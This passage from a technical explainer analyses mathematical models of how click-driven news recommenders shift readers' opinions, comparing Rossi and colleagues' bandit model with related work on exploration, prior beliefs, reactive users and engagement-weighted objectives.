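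*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2024) reports a similar tendency in a different bandit model, where algorithms that exploit more can polarise users' preferences.

### The simulations

Apart from the individual runs they plot, Rossi and colleagues ran four main sets of simulations.

| What varied | α, β, γ | Runs | Articles per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with ε = 0.05 and with random recommendations | 0.15, 0.70, 0.15 | 1,000 per prejudice | 1,000 |
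| Prejudice, over the same range, with ε = 0.05 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 1,000 per prejudice | 5,000 |
| The three weights, in 116 combinations, for prejudices of 0 and 0.33 | Varied | 1,000 per combination | 1,000 |
| ε, in 17 steps from 0.001 to 0.5, for a prejudice of 0.33 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 100 per step | 5,000 |

For each run, they averaged the reader's opinion over all the articles. In the first set, random recommendations produced a single band of results for each prejudice. With ε = 0.05, the results split into two bands, both close to the predicted values. The gap between the bands is 0.90 for these weights, which is twice the opinion distortion.

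For readers without a prejudice, the formulas imply that the average CTR rises in a straight line as the gap between the two long-run opinions widens. The simulated averages from the runs with different weights followed this line. Readers with a prejudice of 0.33 clicked somewhat more, and their CTR also rose with the gap.

In the last set, the pairs of distortion and gain followed the predicted curve. At ε = 0.05, the formula gives a distortion of 0.30 in either direction for this reader. It gives a CTR gain of 23.4 points in +1-majority runs and 3.6 points in −1-majority runs.

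The second set is the basis for the finding that most opinions become more extreme, meaning further from zero than the prejudice. According to the formulas, if most articles agree with the reader's prejudice, the opinion becomes more extreme unless the prejudice is already beyond 1 − 2ε, or 0.90. A reader at 0.95 sees articles whose average position is 0.90, so their opinion becomes slightly milder. If most articles disagree with the prejudice, readers with a prejudice weaker than 0.18 end up with a more extreme opinion on the opposite side. Readers with a stronger prejudice become milder if the system settles on mostly disagreeing articles, which depends on the prejudice and the weights.

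Random recommendations make any non-neutral opinion milder on average, so the recommender causes the movement towards the extremes. "Most" is harder to interpret because it refers to runs spread evenly over prejudices from −1 to 1. A real population might have many people near zero or many near the ends, which would change the share whose opinions become more extreme.

Distance from zero also doesn't capture some large changes of opinion. In the equal-weights example, the −1-majority run moves the reader's opinion from 0.30 to −0.30. The reader has changed sides but is as extreme as before by this measure.

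### One reader, one issue, two positions

Some of the movement outwards occurs because articles can take only two positions, +1 and −1. Unless the reader is already at one end, any article that agrees with them is more extreme than they are. A reader whose opinion and prejudice are both 0.30 would stay there after reading an article at 0.30, but the aggregator has no such article.

Dandekar and colleagues prove that when people repeatedly average one another's opinions, their disagreement, weighted by how strongly they influence each other, cannot increase. The reader in Rossi and colleagues' model also forms opinions by averaging, but can still become more extreme because the articles stay fixed at two extreme positions and the recommender mostly shows articles from one of them. Rossi and colleagues argue that two positions are a fair approximation where news outlets are partisan. The approximation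 is poor for an aggregator that also carries balanced reporting, and in a related model with many users and graded positions, neutral content reduced polarisation.

The click rule similarly favors extreme articles, which *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (2024) calls "extremity confirmation bias". If the aggregator did offer a reader with an opinion of 0.30 an article that matched it exactly, the click probability would be 54.5%, compared with 65% for an article at +1.

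The rule also makes clicks far more common than on real services such as Outbrain. Dividing every click probability by 50 would leave the long-run opinions in each kind of run unchanged and reduce the CTR gain to a fiftieth of its size. But each position's record would take much longer to become reliable, so chance would have more influence on which position took the lead.

Articles for and against have equal influence in the model, which may not be realistic. Secară and Opre (2026), in *Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News*, had 228 people in Romania read one article a day over two weeks. Stated attitudes to dietary supplements rose by 0.30 standard deviations among those who read only favourable articles and fell by 1.02 among those who read only unfavourable ones. These were full articles about health products, so the figures may not apply to political headlines.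 If the same imbalance applied to immigration, γ would need to be larger for one position than the other, and the effects of random recommendations would no longer average out to zero.

The model assumes that headlines can persuade the reader without a click. Rossi and colleagues call this assumption conservative, arguing that influence through clicks alone could only make the bias stronger. If the reader's opinion changed only when they clicked, random recommendations would leave it at 0.30 on average instead of lowering it to 0.15, because the reader clicks more often on articles they agree with. With 95% of articles in favour, it would settle at about 0.64 instead of 0.60, which supports the claim.

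Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, make a different assumption about what happens between clicks. When their user skips an article, the opinion moves back towards the prejudice:

o(t+1) = (α·o₀ + β·o(t)) ÷ (α + β).

Combined with the click rule above, this would take our reader to only about 0.58. Relative to random recommendations, the baseline in the definition of opinion distortion, the effect is also smaller under the two alternatives (about 0.34 and 0.28) than in the original model (0.45). Whether the assumption is conservative therefore depends on how readers behave between clicks and on the baseline.

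The prejudice never changes during a run. If the aggregator switched to random recommendations after a thousand articles in favour, the average opinion would move half the distance back towards 0.15 within two articles. The distortion therefore fades soon after the one-sided recommendations stop. The model cannot represent people who have really been converted, because their opinions would not return so quickly.

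The reader in the model also has no friends or other sources of news, and cannot leave. Rossi and colleagues point to research on Facebook in which people's social connections filtered political content more than the algorithm did. Their recommender also cannot learn from similar readers, although doing so might prevent some of the unlucky starts that lead to the wrong majority. *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) still uses the single-reader model as a baseline, and extends it to connected users with opinions on several topics.

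In a 2022 talk, Rossi and colleagues described the model as conceptual and hard to check against data. Estimating its three weights would require a record of what a platform showed each person, what that person clicked on and what they believed at each point. The researchers noted that good data on the whole feedback loop are scarce.

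## How the weight on prior beliefs changes the trade-off

The example reader gives equal weight to their prejudice and to the latest article, and the recommender can end up showing them mostly articles on either side. Rossi and colleagues find that if a reader gives their prejudice enough weight (a large enough α), the recommender can't keep showing mostly articles against it, and ends up showing mostly articles that agree with it. But it also gets fewer clicks from such readers, because articles have less effect on them.

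### When a majority against the prejudice can last

If the reader's prejudice is positive, a run has the *right majority* when most articles are in favour and the *wrong majority* when most are against. These labels are based on the prejudice, which is only one possible standard for the best recommendation.

A wrong majority lasts only if articles against keep the higher click-through rate. By the click rule, this requires the reader's long-run opinion to be negative. With the formula for the long-run opinion in a −1-majority run, this means

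(α·o₀ − γ(1 − 2ε)) ÷ (α + γ) < 0,

which is the same as

o₀ < (γ ÷ α)(1 − 2ε).

If the two sides are equal, the average opinion is zero and both positions have a click-through rate of 50%. The right-hand side is therefore the strongest prejudice at which a wrong majority can persist.

A wrong majority of articles can persist if it lowers the reader's opinion more than the prejudice raises it. With each article, the prejudice adds α·o₀ to the opinion, while a wrong majority subtracts γ(1 − 2ε) on average. For the example reader, with α = γ = 0.15, o₀ = 0.30 and ε = 0.05, the prejudice adds 0.045 and the articles subtract 0.135. With these weights, the limit on o₀ is 0.90, so a wrong majority can persist for almost anyone who weighs prejudice and articles equally.

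The same argument applies to negative prejudices with the signs reversed, which gives three ranges. For α = 0.20, γ = 0.10 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.45.

| Prejudice | Majority that can last |
|---|---|
| Below −0.45 | Against only |
| From −0.45 to 0.45 | Either |
| Above 0.45 | In favour only |

If α is smaller than γ(1 − 2ε), the limit is above 1 and the middle range covers every possible reader.

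The derivation assumes that one position has led since the third article, works out the average opinion this would produce, and checks whether that opinion would keep the position in the lead. This does not prove what happens in every run, so Rossi and colleagues write that only one majority "seems possible" outside the middle range. In their 2022 talk, they describe both majorities within the range as "theoretically allowed in the long run", which leaves open how often each occurs.

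The evidence for the limit comes from simulation. In the runs that used the table's weights, the majorities matched the three ranges very well.

### Recovering from an unlucky start

A heavier weight on prior beliefs does little to prevent an unlucky start. If α rises from 0.05 to 0.25 while β stays at 0.70, the chance that articles against are ahead after the first two falls only from 13.6% to 12.5%. The weight has a much larger effect on what happens after that.

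Suppose a reader with α = 0.25 and γ = 0.05 skips the first article in favour and clicks on the first one against. The recommender now shows articles against 95% of the time, but the reader's average opinion falls only to 0.10. They click on about 45% of the articles against and would click on 55% of those in favour. About one in every 20 articles the recommender shows is in favour. If the reader clicks on the first of these, the click rate for articles in favour rises to 1 out of 2, or 50%, which is often higher than the rate for articles against.

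With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.25, the same start moves the reader's average opinion to −0.70. They then click on 85% of articles against and only 15% of test articles in favour. Even if they click on the first test article, the click rate for articles in favour is only 50%, far too low to overtake the rate for articles against, and later tests will usually lower it.

### The simulations with 116 sets of weights

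In the paper's appendix, Rossi and colleagues describe the simulations with 116 sets of weights, all with ε = 0.05. They took 66 sets from a regular grid and picked the other 50 at random. They ran each set 1,000 times for a neutral reader and 1,000 times for one with a prejudice of 0.33.

For the neutral reader, about half the runs had a majority in favour, whatever the weights. The average click-through rate rose gradually from 50% where γ = 0 to about 90% where α = 0. The long-run formulas give 50% and 90.5%. Articles have no influence when γ = 0, so the reader remains neutral and clicks on half of them. When α = 0, the reader's prior belief has no weight, and the reader moves almost all the way to whichever side the recommender favours.

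For the reader with a prejudice of 0.33, the share of runs with the right majority ranged from half to all, depending on the weights. The share grew as α rose relative to γ, with a sharp change along a straight line. The limit derived above predicts such a line at α ≈ 2.7γ. Where α was large and γ small, every run had the right majority. The click-through rate again rose from the γ = 0 side to the α = 0 side. Other prejudices gave similar results.

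Rossi and colleagues conclude that a heavier weight on the user's prior belief makes it easier for the recommender to identify the better position but reduces the clicks it can collect. The simulations are good evidence that this is true of the model, but they use the same equations as the analysis, so they are not evidence of how firmly real readers hold their beliefs.

### Firm and persuadable readers compared

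The next table applies the long-run formulas to four readers, all with β = 0.70, a prejudice of 0.30 and an exploration rate of 0.05. With β fixed, γ falls as α rises.

| Prior weight α | Influence weight γ | Opinion, right majority | CTR, right majority | Opinion, wrong majority | CTR, wrong majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 86% | −0.70 | 81.5% |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 77% | −0.30 | 63.5% |
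| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 72.5% | −0.10 | 54.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 68% | – | Not sustainable |

The aggregator gets more clicks by showing the wrong position to the most persuadable reader (81.5%) than by showing the right one to the reader with the firmest opinions (68%). All four readers would have responded the same way to the first article. If their opinions had never changed, a feed with 95% of its articles in favour would have had a click-through rate of 63.5% for each of them, so any clicks above that rate come from changing their opinions.

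An operator who looked only at clicks would therefore consider the recommender most successful with the most persuadable reader, although it is least likely to find that reader's original preference. Clicks also give the operator little reason to look for the mistake, since the wrong majority loses only 4.5 clicks per 100 articles for the reader with α = 0.05, compared with 13.5 for α = 0.15 and 18 for α = 0.20. Yet the mistake has a large effect on a persuadable reader's opinion, which differs by 1.5 between the two majorities on a scale only 2 wide.

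A heavier prior weight reduces clicks only for some readers. In a right-majority run, the long-run opinion is a weighted average of the prejudice and 1 − 2ε, which is 0.90 here. Raising α moves the average towards the prejudice, so it lowers the average only if the prejudice is below 0.90. For a reader with a prejudice of 1, raising α from 0.05 to 0.25 would increase the click-through rate from about 91% to 94%, because the occasional opposing article would have less effect.

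A related model supports the part of the conclusion about influence. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) consider a user who repeatedly receives the same recommendation. If the user always clicks, their long-run opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion and the recommendation. The weight on the original opinion is α ÷ (1 − β), which equals α ÷ (α + γ), the weight in Rossi and colleagues' formula. They also prove that a higher α weakens the recommendation's influence on users who deliberately click less over time. However, their proofs assume a recommender that never changes its choice, so they don't show whether a firm prior makes the better position easier to find.

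### The price of ruling out the wrong majority

More exploration lowers the limit on the prejudice, so an operator could in principle raise ε until a wrong majority can't persist. Rossi and colleagues do not calculate what this would cost in clicks, but the answer follows from their formulas. The wrong majority stops being sustainable when

1 − 2ε = α·o₀ ÷ γ.

Substituting this into the formula for the click-through rate in a right-majority run gives

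CTR = ½ + α²·o₀² ÷ (γ(α + γ)).

This applies only if the limit was binding to begin with. For the four readers, the results are as follows.

| Prior weight α | Exploration rate needed | CTR at that rate | CTR at ε = 0.05, right majority | CTR at ε = 0.05, wrong majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 50.3% | 86% | 81.5% |
| 0.15 | 0.35 | 54.5% | 77% | 63.5% |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 62% | 72.5% | 54.5% |
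| 0.25 | 0.05 (no change) | 68% | 68% | Not sustainable |

For the most persuadable reader, the operator would have to choose articles almost at random and would lose nearly all the benefit of personalisation. For the firmest reader, it would not have to give up any of that benefit. The example reader, with α = 0.15, lies between them. With ε at 0.35, the aggregator would get only 4.5 more clicks per 100 articles than with random recommendations, and the reader's average opinion would be 0.30, the same as at the start.

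With α = 0.20, raising the exploration rate would gain 7.5 clicks per 100 articles in runs that would otherwise have the wrong majority and lose 10.5 in the others. The operator would gain clicks overall only if more than 58% of runs would otherwise have the wrong majority. That is unlikely, since in the appendix simulations a reader with a similar prejudice got the right majority at least half the time. An operator who cares only about clicks would therefore keep the lower exploration rate and accept some wrong majorities.

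To choose the right exploration rate for a reader, the operator would need to know the reader's prejudice and weights, but the prejudice is what the recommender has to estimate. To be safe with every reader, however mild and persuadable, the operator would have to recommend at random.

### Exploring first and exploiting later

Permanently raising the exploration rate avoids the wrong majority but gives up many clicks. The aggregator could instead recommend at random for a while, see which position gets more clicks, and then favour it. Under random recommendations, the average opinion is α·o₀ ÷ (α + γ), which has the same sign as the prejudice. This average also equals the gap between the two positions' click-through rates, so it determines how long the random period must be.

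For the same four readers, the table gives rough estimates of how many random articles would reduce the chance of picking the wrong position to 5%. The estimates use a normal approximation and allow for the fluctuations in opinion that each article causes.

| Prior weight α | Gap between the click-through rates | Random articles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 points | 1,700 |
| 0.15 | 15 points | 140 |
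| 0.20 | 20 points | 70 |
| 0.25 | 25 points | 40 |

In these figures, a firm prior makes the recommender's task much easier. The firmest and most persuadable readers have the same prejudice, but the aggregator needs about a fortieth as many articles to find it in the firmest reader.

For the example reader, the aggregator gets 13.5 fewer clicks per 100 articles during the 140 random articles than it would in a wrong-majority run. Afterwards, with the right majority, it gets 13.5 more per 100 than in that run, so it breaks even after 280 articles in total. If the run would have had the right majority anyway, the aggregator loses about 38 clicks during the random period and gains nothing later.

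The most persuadable reader would need to see 1,700 random articles on a single issue, which would take nearly six months at ten a day. Even compared with a wrong-majority run, the aggregator would then need about 12,000 more articles to make up for the lost clicks. No operator would do this to gain clicks, though one that wanted to learn the reader's initial opinion might accept a shorter trial with a higher risk of error.

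### Nearly neutral readers and slow readers

A heavy prior weight helps the recommender only if the reader's prejudice clearly favours one side. Suppose a reader has a prejudice of 0.02 and articles don't influence them at all. They click on 51% of articles in favour and 49% of articles against. After 50 random articles, the wrong position would have about a 44% chance of having the higher click-through rate. Reducing this chance to 5% would take about 6,800 articles.

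A wrong majority can't persist indefinitely for this reader, since the limit is zero when γ = 0, but it may last longer than anyone keeps reading the news. The mistake does little harm, because the wrong majority brings only 1.8 fewer clicks per 100 articles and the reader hardly minds which side they see.

Since the memory weight β affects only speed, a reader with α = γ = 0.05 and β = 0.90 has the same limit and the same possible end points as the example reader. But the distance between the first reader's average opinion and its long-run value halves every six or seven articles instead of every two.

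This slowness may still affect which majority a run ends up with. If the reader's opinion changes slowly, more of the early clicks reflect the prejudice, so the recommender has more time to correct an unlucky start before its articles change the reader's mind. In the model by Lankireddy and colleagues, too, how fast preferences change relative to the algorithm's estimates doesn't affect which end states are possible.

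All of this assumes that readers already know their own tastes. When readers are still discovering them, a strong prior belief can block learning instead of helping it.

### Which opinion should count

In a wrong-majority run, the recommender is right about the reader it has helped to produce and wrong about the one it first met.

We can't tell from the recommender's accuracy which of these matters. Lankireddy and colleagues study an algorithm that assumes people's tastes are fixed, when in fact the user's preferences move towards whatever it recommends. At every possible end state, the algorithm's estimate of the user's preferences is correct, so an operator who compared its predictions with the user's behaviour would find nothing wrong. If the algorithm exploits enough, there can be several end states, and the user's early preferences help determine which one they reach.

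One argument for going by a reader's prejudice rather than their present opinion is that the present opinion depends so much on luck. Two readers with the same prejudice and the same weights can end up at 0.60 and −0.30 because one of them happened to skip the first pro-immigration headline. But a prejudice may also be an accident, of upbringing for instance, and people often change their minds for good reasons. The model can't represent such reasons because its articles have a position but no arguments or facts, so it can't distinguish a reader who has learned something from one who has only seen a lot of headlines.

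Long-run clicks are another possible standard, and in this model they agree with the prejudice. The right majority always brings more clicks than the wrong one, by

(1 − 2ε) × α·o₀ ÷ (α + γ).

If Rossi and colleagues' "best recommendation" means the position that could bring the most clicks, it is also the position that matches the reader's prejudice. This agreement depends on the prior weight, α. If α is zero, recommending mostly one position brings as many clicks as recommending mostly the other, and random recommendations leave the reader neutral on average, so later exploration cannot recover the reader's original opinion.

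So far, the best recommendation has been one of two positions. It could also be a policy that balances clicks against changes in opinion. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh define a user's utility in this way. If every click is worth 1 to the user, their formula becomes

utility = λ × CTR − (1 − λ) × |final opinion − original opinion|,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the importance of clicks. For the example reader, the right majority brings a click-through rate of 77% and moves the average opinion by 0.30. Random recommendations bring 50% and move it by 0.15. The right majority is therefore better for this reader if λ is above about 0.36. The wrong majority is always worse than the right one, and it is better than random recommendations only if λ is above 0.77.

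The value of λ at which the right majority becomes better than random recommendations also depends on the prior weight. It is 0.41 for the reader with α = 0.05 and 0.22 for the reader with α = 0.25. By this standard, personalisation is easier to justify for firm readers because it changes their opinions less, although it also brings fewer clicks from them.

Mariano and Frasca propose a different baseline, the opinions users would have had without recommendations. Their recommender gets a reward for matching users' opinions and penalties for moving those opinions away from the baseline, for extreme opinions, and for strong recommendations. Each part has its own weight, so the operator has to explicitly decide how much to value engagement.

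They prove that the engagement weight cannot safely be too large. For one user and one issue, their condition for a stable outcome is

deviation weight + polarisation weight > (engagement weight)² ÷ (4 × exposure weight),

where the exposure weight sets the penalty for strong recommendations. If the other three weights are all 1, the engagement weight must be below about 2.8. Above that, the recommendations that score best may drive opinions further and further out, or there may be no best recommendations at all. Opinions in their model have no upper limit, so the result is a warning about the objective more than a forecast of what users would do.

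Without recommendations, a reader with no friends would hold an opinion equal to their prejudice. For a reader with friends, the opinion and the prejudice can have opposite signs. Suppose a reader has a prejudice of 0.30 and a friend whose opinion stays at −0.60, and gives the friend twice as much weight as the prejudice. Without a recommender, the reader's opinion would settle at (0.30 − 2 × 0.60) ÷ 3 = −0.30. The best position on immigration is then "for" if judged by the prejudice and "against" if judged by the opinion the reader would hold without recommendations. A recommender that shows this reader mostly articles against immigration may have found the reader's preference or merely reinforced the friend's, and the reader's clicks would look the same in both cases.

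## Results under other models of the user and the recommender

In Rossi and colleagues' model, the user has a fixed prejudice, takes in every headline, never withholds a click and talks to nobody. The recommender relies only on its record of past clicks. Other researchers have changed each of these assumptions. Most of the earlier conclusions still hold in some form, but one can reverse. If users withhold clicks to protect their opinions, a heavier prior weight can bring more clicks instead of fewer.

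### Tastes with no fixed prior

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, drop the prejudice altogether. They represent a user's taste as an arrow of length 1 and each item as another such arrow. The user's affinity for an item is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. After each recommendation,

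new taste = old taste + η × affinity × item, rescaled to length 1,

where η sets how impressionable the user is. Users move towards items they like and away from items they dislike.

Suppose the system keeps recommending one item that the user already likes a little. Each recommendation divides the tangent of the angle between the user and the item by 1 + η. If η = 0.1 and the user starts 60° from the item, the user's affinity for it starts at 0.5. After 10 recommendations the angle is 34° and the affinity is 0.83. After 20, the angle is 14° and the affinity is 0.97.

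Regret in this model is the shortfall from a perfect affinity of 1. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total never exceeds

(1 + η)² ÷ (η² + 2η) × (1 ÷ initial affinity² − 1),

which is about 17 in the example. The actual total is about 4.5, whether the system makes a hundred recommendations or a million. With fixed tastes, even good bandit methods keep losing a little more as time goes on. Here the losses stop because the user comes to like whatever the system shows.

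The system therefore needs very little information about the user. It can recommend any item on the same side as the user's taste, meaning less than 90° away, so a high rating at the end is poor evidence that the system chose well at the start. If the right side is unknown, the system can show one item for a while, add up the responses, and switch to an item on the other side if the sum is negative. With noisy responses, the expected regret of this method grows only with the logarithm of the number of recommendations.

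Whether a recommender's mistake can sustain itself depends on how users react to unwelcome content. In the opinion model, articles on the wrong side persuade the reader, who then clicks on them enough that the recommender keeps showing them. This problem disappears in Dean and Morgenstern's model, where a disliked item repels the user, so the ratings get worse and the mistake becomes easier to detect.

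Dean and Morgenstern then consider the harder task of keeping the user's taste where it started, scoring the system by the cosine between the user's current and initial tastes. Repeating any single item fails unless the item matches the initial taste exactly. In the example, the user ends up 60° from where they started, and the system loses about half a point on every recommendation from then on.

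A random mixture of items can do much better. If the system has one item 30° to the left of the user's initial taste and another 30° to the right, it can show each half the time, and their pulls roughly cancel. Items 60° to either side would not work, because a user who drifted far enough towards one would start to dislike the other, and both items would then push the user's taste the same way.

With a suitable mixture of items, regret against the initial taste grows only logarithmically with the number of recommendations. But the system must know the initial taste and have items whose mixture centres on it, and the user must become steadily less impressionable. If the mixture centres on a slightly different taste, the bound on regret gains a term proportional to the number of recommendations. Dean and Morgenstern also give conditions under which a system can infer the initial taste from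 the user's reactions, even though its recommendations change the user's taste.

The gap between collecting engagement and serving the user's original preference is wider without a fixed prior, because a recommender needs one fact about the user to collect engagement but a full description of the user to serve that preference.

### When a population looks unchanged

*The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) keeps the opinion equation and its three weights but models a whole population. Opinions and recommendations can now take any value. The recommender gets a higher reward the closer its recommendation is to the user's opinion. It repeats the recommendation that has earned the highest reward so far and tries a random one at regular intervals.

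Their clearest example removes this exploration after the first step. Each user gets one random recommendation and then sees it forever. Initial opinions follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the recommendations come from the same bell curve. A user's opinion ends up at

w × initial opinion + (1 − w) × recommendation, where w = α ÷ (α + γ).

The average squared change in a user's opinion is 2(1 − w)²σ², and the final standard deviation of the population is σ√(w² + (1 − w)²). The table applies these formulas with β = 0.70. The typical change is the square root of the average squared change.

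| Prior weight α | Typical change per user | Spread of opinions afterwards | Users who change sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41σ | 1.00σ | 50% |
| 0.05 | 1.18σ | 0.85σ | 44% |
| 0.15 | 0.71σ | 0.71σ | 25% |
| 0.25 | 0.24σ | 0.85σ | 6% |

In the first row, half the users have changed sides, but a survey would show the same distribution as before. The second and fourth rows show the persuadable and firm readers from the previous section, respectively. Both groups end with the same distribution, although the persuadable readers have moved five times as far.

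More exploration can make opinion change easier to see in the population even when individuals change less. If each user with α = 0.05 received a new random recommendation every time, the typical change would be only 0.90σ, but the spread of opinions would shrink to 0.39σ, which would be visible in any survey. In simulations with a low prior weight, Lanzetti and colleagues also found that the population changed least under the settings that changed individuals most. This pattern faded as the prior weight rose.

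The example is a special case because the recommendations have the same distribution as the users' opinions. A feed that favoured one side for everybody would move the average opinion. But a stable average is no evidence that a recommender has left individual opinions unchanged, so researchers have to question the same people more than once to measure opinion distortion.

Personalisation can also make users' tastes less varied without pushing anyone to an extreme. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, if every user repeatedly gets the item closest to their taste, users who started near the same item end up with the same taste. They call this *mode collapse*.

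### Users who hold back their clicks

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh consider *reactive users*, who, unlike users in the models so far, ignore some recommendations to protect their original opinions. In their model, a user's opinion moves towards an article only after a click and otherwise drifts back towards the prejudice.

Their first paper divides time into blocks and compares three clicking habits. One user always clicks. Another clicks on fewer articles in each block than in the one before. A third clicks less only if their opinion at the end of a block is too far from where it started.

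Each user in the table starts out entirely against immigration (−1) and keeps receiving articles entirely in favour (+1). The table uses the weights from the paper's simulations, α = 0.25 and β = 0.20, with blocks of eight articles. The third user accepts a drift of up to 0.1, but clicks on three fewer articles in the next block if the drift is larger. Utility is the measure introduced earlier, with equal weight on clicks and on keeping the original opinion. Every click is worth 1.

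| Habit | Articles clicked in the long run | Opinion at the end of a block | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always click | 8 in 8 | 0.38 | −0.19 |
| Click less in every block | None | −1.00 | 0 |
| Click less only after too much drift | 2 in 8 | −0.99 | 0.12 |

The third habit does best here, but the utility formula overstates how well it does because it counts the user's opinion only at the end. This user clicks on the first two articles of each block, and their opinion swings from −0.99 to about 0.32 before returning. A user who cared more about clicks would do better to click on everything.

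The second paper replaces blocks with a click probability. Whenever the user's opinion is further from their original one than they tolerate, the user divides this probability by a fixed number, and they never raise it. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that the click probability falls to zero if clicking on everything would take the user past this tolerance. This happens because, as long as the probability stays above some positive level, the user will eventually click enough times in a row to exceed the tolerance and reduce the probability again.

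This can reverse the effect of the prior weight on clicks described earlier. Suppose two users have a prejudice of 0.30, a memory weight of 0.20 and a tolerance of 0.40, and both keep receiving articles in favour. If they always clicked, the user with a prior weight of α = 0.20 would drift by 0.53, which exceeds the tolerance, so this user eventually stops clicking. The user with α = 0.60 would drift by only 0.18 and never has a reason to click less. For passive readers with this prejudice, Rossi and colleagues' model gives the opposite result.

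Users' caution can also give the platform a reason to respect their original opinions. In the simulations where the platform tried different recommendations, it was more likely to find one close to users' existing opinions, and users had less need to withhold clicks. But a platform that treats every missing click as dislike will misinterpret cautious users, who may be avoiding articles they would find persuasive.

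Friends limit how much a single user can achieve by not clicking. In one simulation, 100 people start at −1 and receive recommendations at +1, and 99 of them always click. By the paper's formulas, those 99 end up at about 0.11. The one cautious user stops clicking but still settles at about −0.78, because the platform continues to influence them through the others.

The rule is harsher than most people's behaviour, since a user who stopped clicking would presumably start again after returning to their old opinion. It also requires users to remember their old opinion and notice how far they have moved from it.

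### Influence that fades with distance

In the opinion model, an article has the same pull on a reader who nearly agrees with it as on one who strongly disagrees. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, assume that people discount recommendations far from their own beliefs. If a person's opinion is x and the recommendation is u, then

new opinion = a × average opinion of friends + (1 − a) × u × e^(−s(u − x)²).

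The number a is the weight a person gives to their friends' average opinion, which can include their own. The sensitivity s determines how quickly influence fades with distance. The paper uses "prior belief" to mean the person's current opinion, so this model has no fixed prejudice. It also has no clicks. The recommender has access to everyone's opinion, and its objective is to move each one to +1.

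When everyone gets the same recommendation, a stronger message can backfire. At s = 4, the threshold is about 0.78. If the recommender broadcasts 0.5, which is below the threshold, everyone's opinion settles at 0.5. If it broadcasts 0.9, a group that starts out agreeing on an opinion above about 0.55 moves to 0.9, but a group that starts lower ends up near 0.05.

This result depends on how the equation handles rejection. As the distance between the message and a person's opinion grows, the recommendation's term shrinks towards zero, which is also the neutral opinion. A person who completely rejects a message therefore moves towards neutrality instead of keeping their opinion. If rejected messages had no effect, a message of 0.9 could fail to raise an opinion of 0.4, but it could not lower it.

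Personal recommendations avoid the problem. The most effective one is always somewhat ahead of the person's current opinion:

u = x ÷ 2 + √(x² ÷ 4 + 1 ÷ (2s)), up to a maximum of 1.

With s = 4, the recommender shows an item at 0.18 to someone at −0.5, one at 0.35 to someone at 0, and one at 0.68 to someone at 0.5. Grünter and colleagues prove that this policy brings everyone to +1 from any starting point, and that no other policy gets them closer to +1 by any given time. Choosing the largest possible effect at each step works as well as planning the whole path. If people's sensitivity is uncertain, the recommender can use the highest plausible value and still bring everyone to +1, though more slowly.

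If an article's influence faded with its distance from the reader's opinion, readers of Rossi and colleagues' aggregator, whose articles are all at +1 or −1, would be safer. A reader at 0.30 would almost completely discount an article at −1, so a few unlucky clicks could not move them to that side. But an aggregator with articles at every position could lead the same reader anywhere in small steps, and no fixed prejudice would pull them back.

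### An objective that rewards engagement too much

The recommender designed by Mariano and Frasca also knows everyone's opinions, so it doesn't have to learn from clicks. They examine whether its objective is sensible. As explained in the previous section, the engagement weight must stay below a limit set by the penalties for polarisation, for deviation from the baseline and for strong recommendations (the exposure penalty).

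A simplified version of one of their examples shows what can happen at the limit. Take one user, one issue and a prejudice of zero. The user's opinion x changes at the rate

−A × x + (u − x),

where u is the recommendation and A is the strength of the user's attachment to their prejudice. Set the engagement weight to 6, the exposure weight to 1, and the polarisation and deviation weights to a total of 9. The recommender then tries to minimise

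9x² − 6xu + u² = (u − 3x)².

The recommender can achieve a perfect score of zero by always recommending three times the user's current opinion, because the reward for engagement then exactly cancels the penalties. If A = 1, this makes the opinion grow at a rate equal to its size, so it doubles about every 0.7 units of time. Opinions in this model have no upper limit, so the growth never stops.

A user with A = 3 would be safe, because the same recommendations would let their opinion return to zero. A firm prior belief therefore protects the user in this model too.

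The longer paper, *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026), adds a penalty for recommendations far from the user's current opinion. This sounds like a strong safeguard but barely changes the limit. For one user and one issue, the condition becomes

deviation + polarisation + mismatch > (engagement + 2 × mismatch)² ÷ (4 × (exposure + mismatch)),

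where each word stands for that term's weight. With the other penalties at 1, the engagement weight must stay below 2.83 without the mismatch penalty and below 2.90 with a mismatch weight of 1. However large the mismatch weight becomes, the limit never exceeds 3. The mismatch penalty is zero when a recommendation matches the user's opinion exactly. For a user with a prejudice of zero, an engagement weight above 3 makes the reward for such a match larger than the other three penalties combined.

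Mariano and Frasca also describe cases in which no policy is best. For any policy, another scores slightly better, so no system can maximize the objective its designers chose.

### Recommenders that plan ahead

The recommender in the opinion model changes people's views as a side effect. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a system whose objective would reward changing them. An algorithm designed to maximise clicks over time can show people what they like, but it can also make them more predictable, so that it can more reliably choose items they will click. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so such an algorithm could get more clicks by making users' views more extreme.

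The opinion model can illustrate this if articles against immigration are made more persuasive. The example reader still has a prejudice of 0.30 and α = γ = 0.15, except that α is 0.05 and γ is 0.25 whenever the reader sees an article against immigration. The table compares two completely one-sided feeds.

| Feed | Click chance, first article | Clicks in first 10 | Clicks in first 100 | Long-run opinion |
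|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in favour | 65% | 7.7 | 81.9 | 0.65 |
| All against | 35% | 7.2 | 87.4 | −0.78 |

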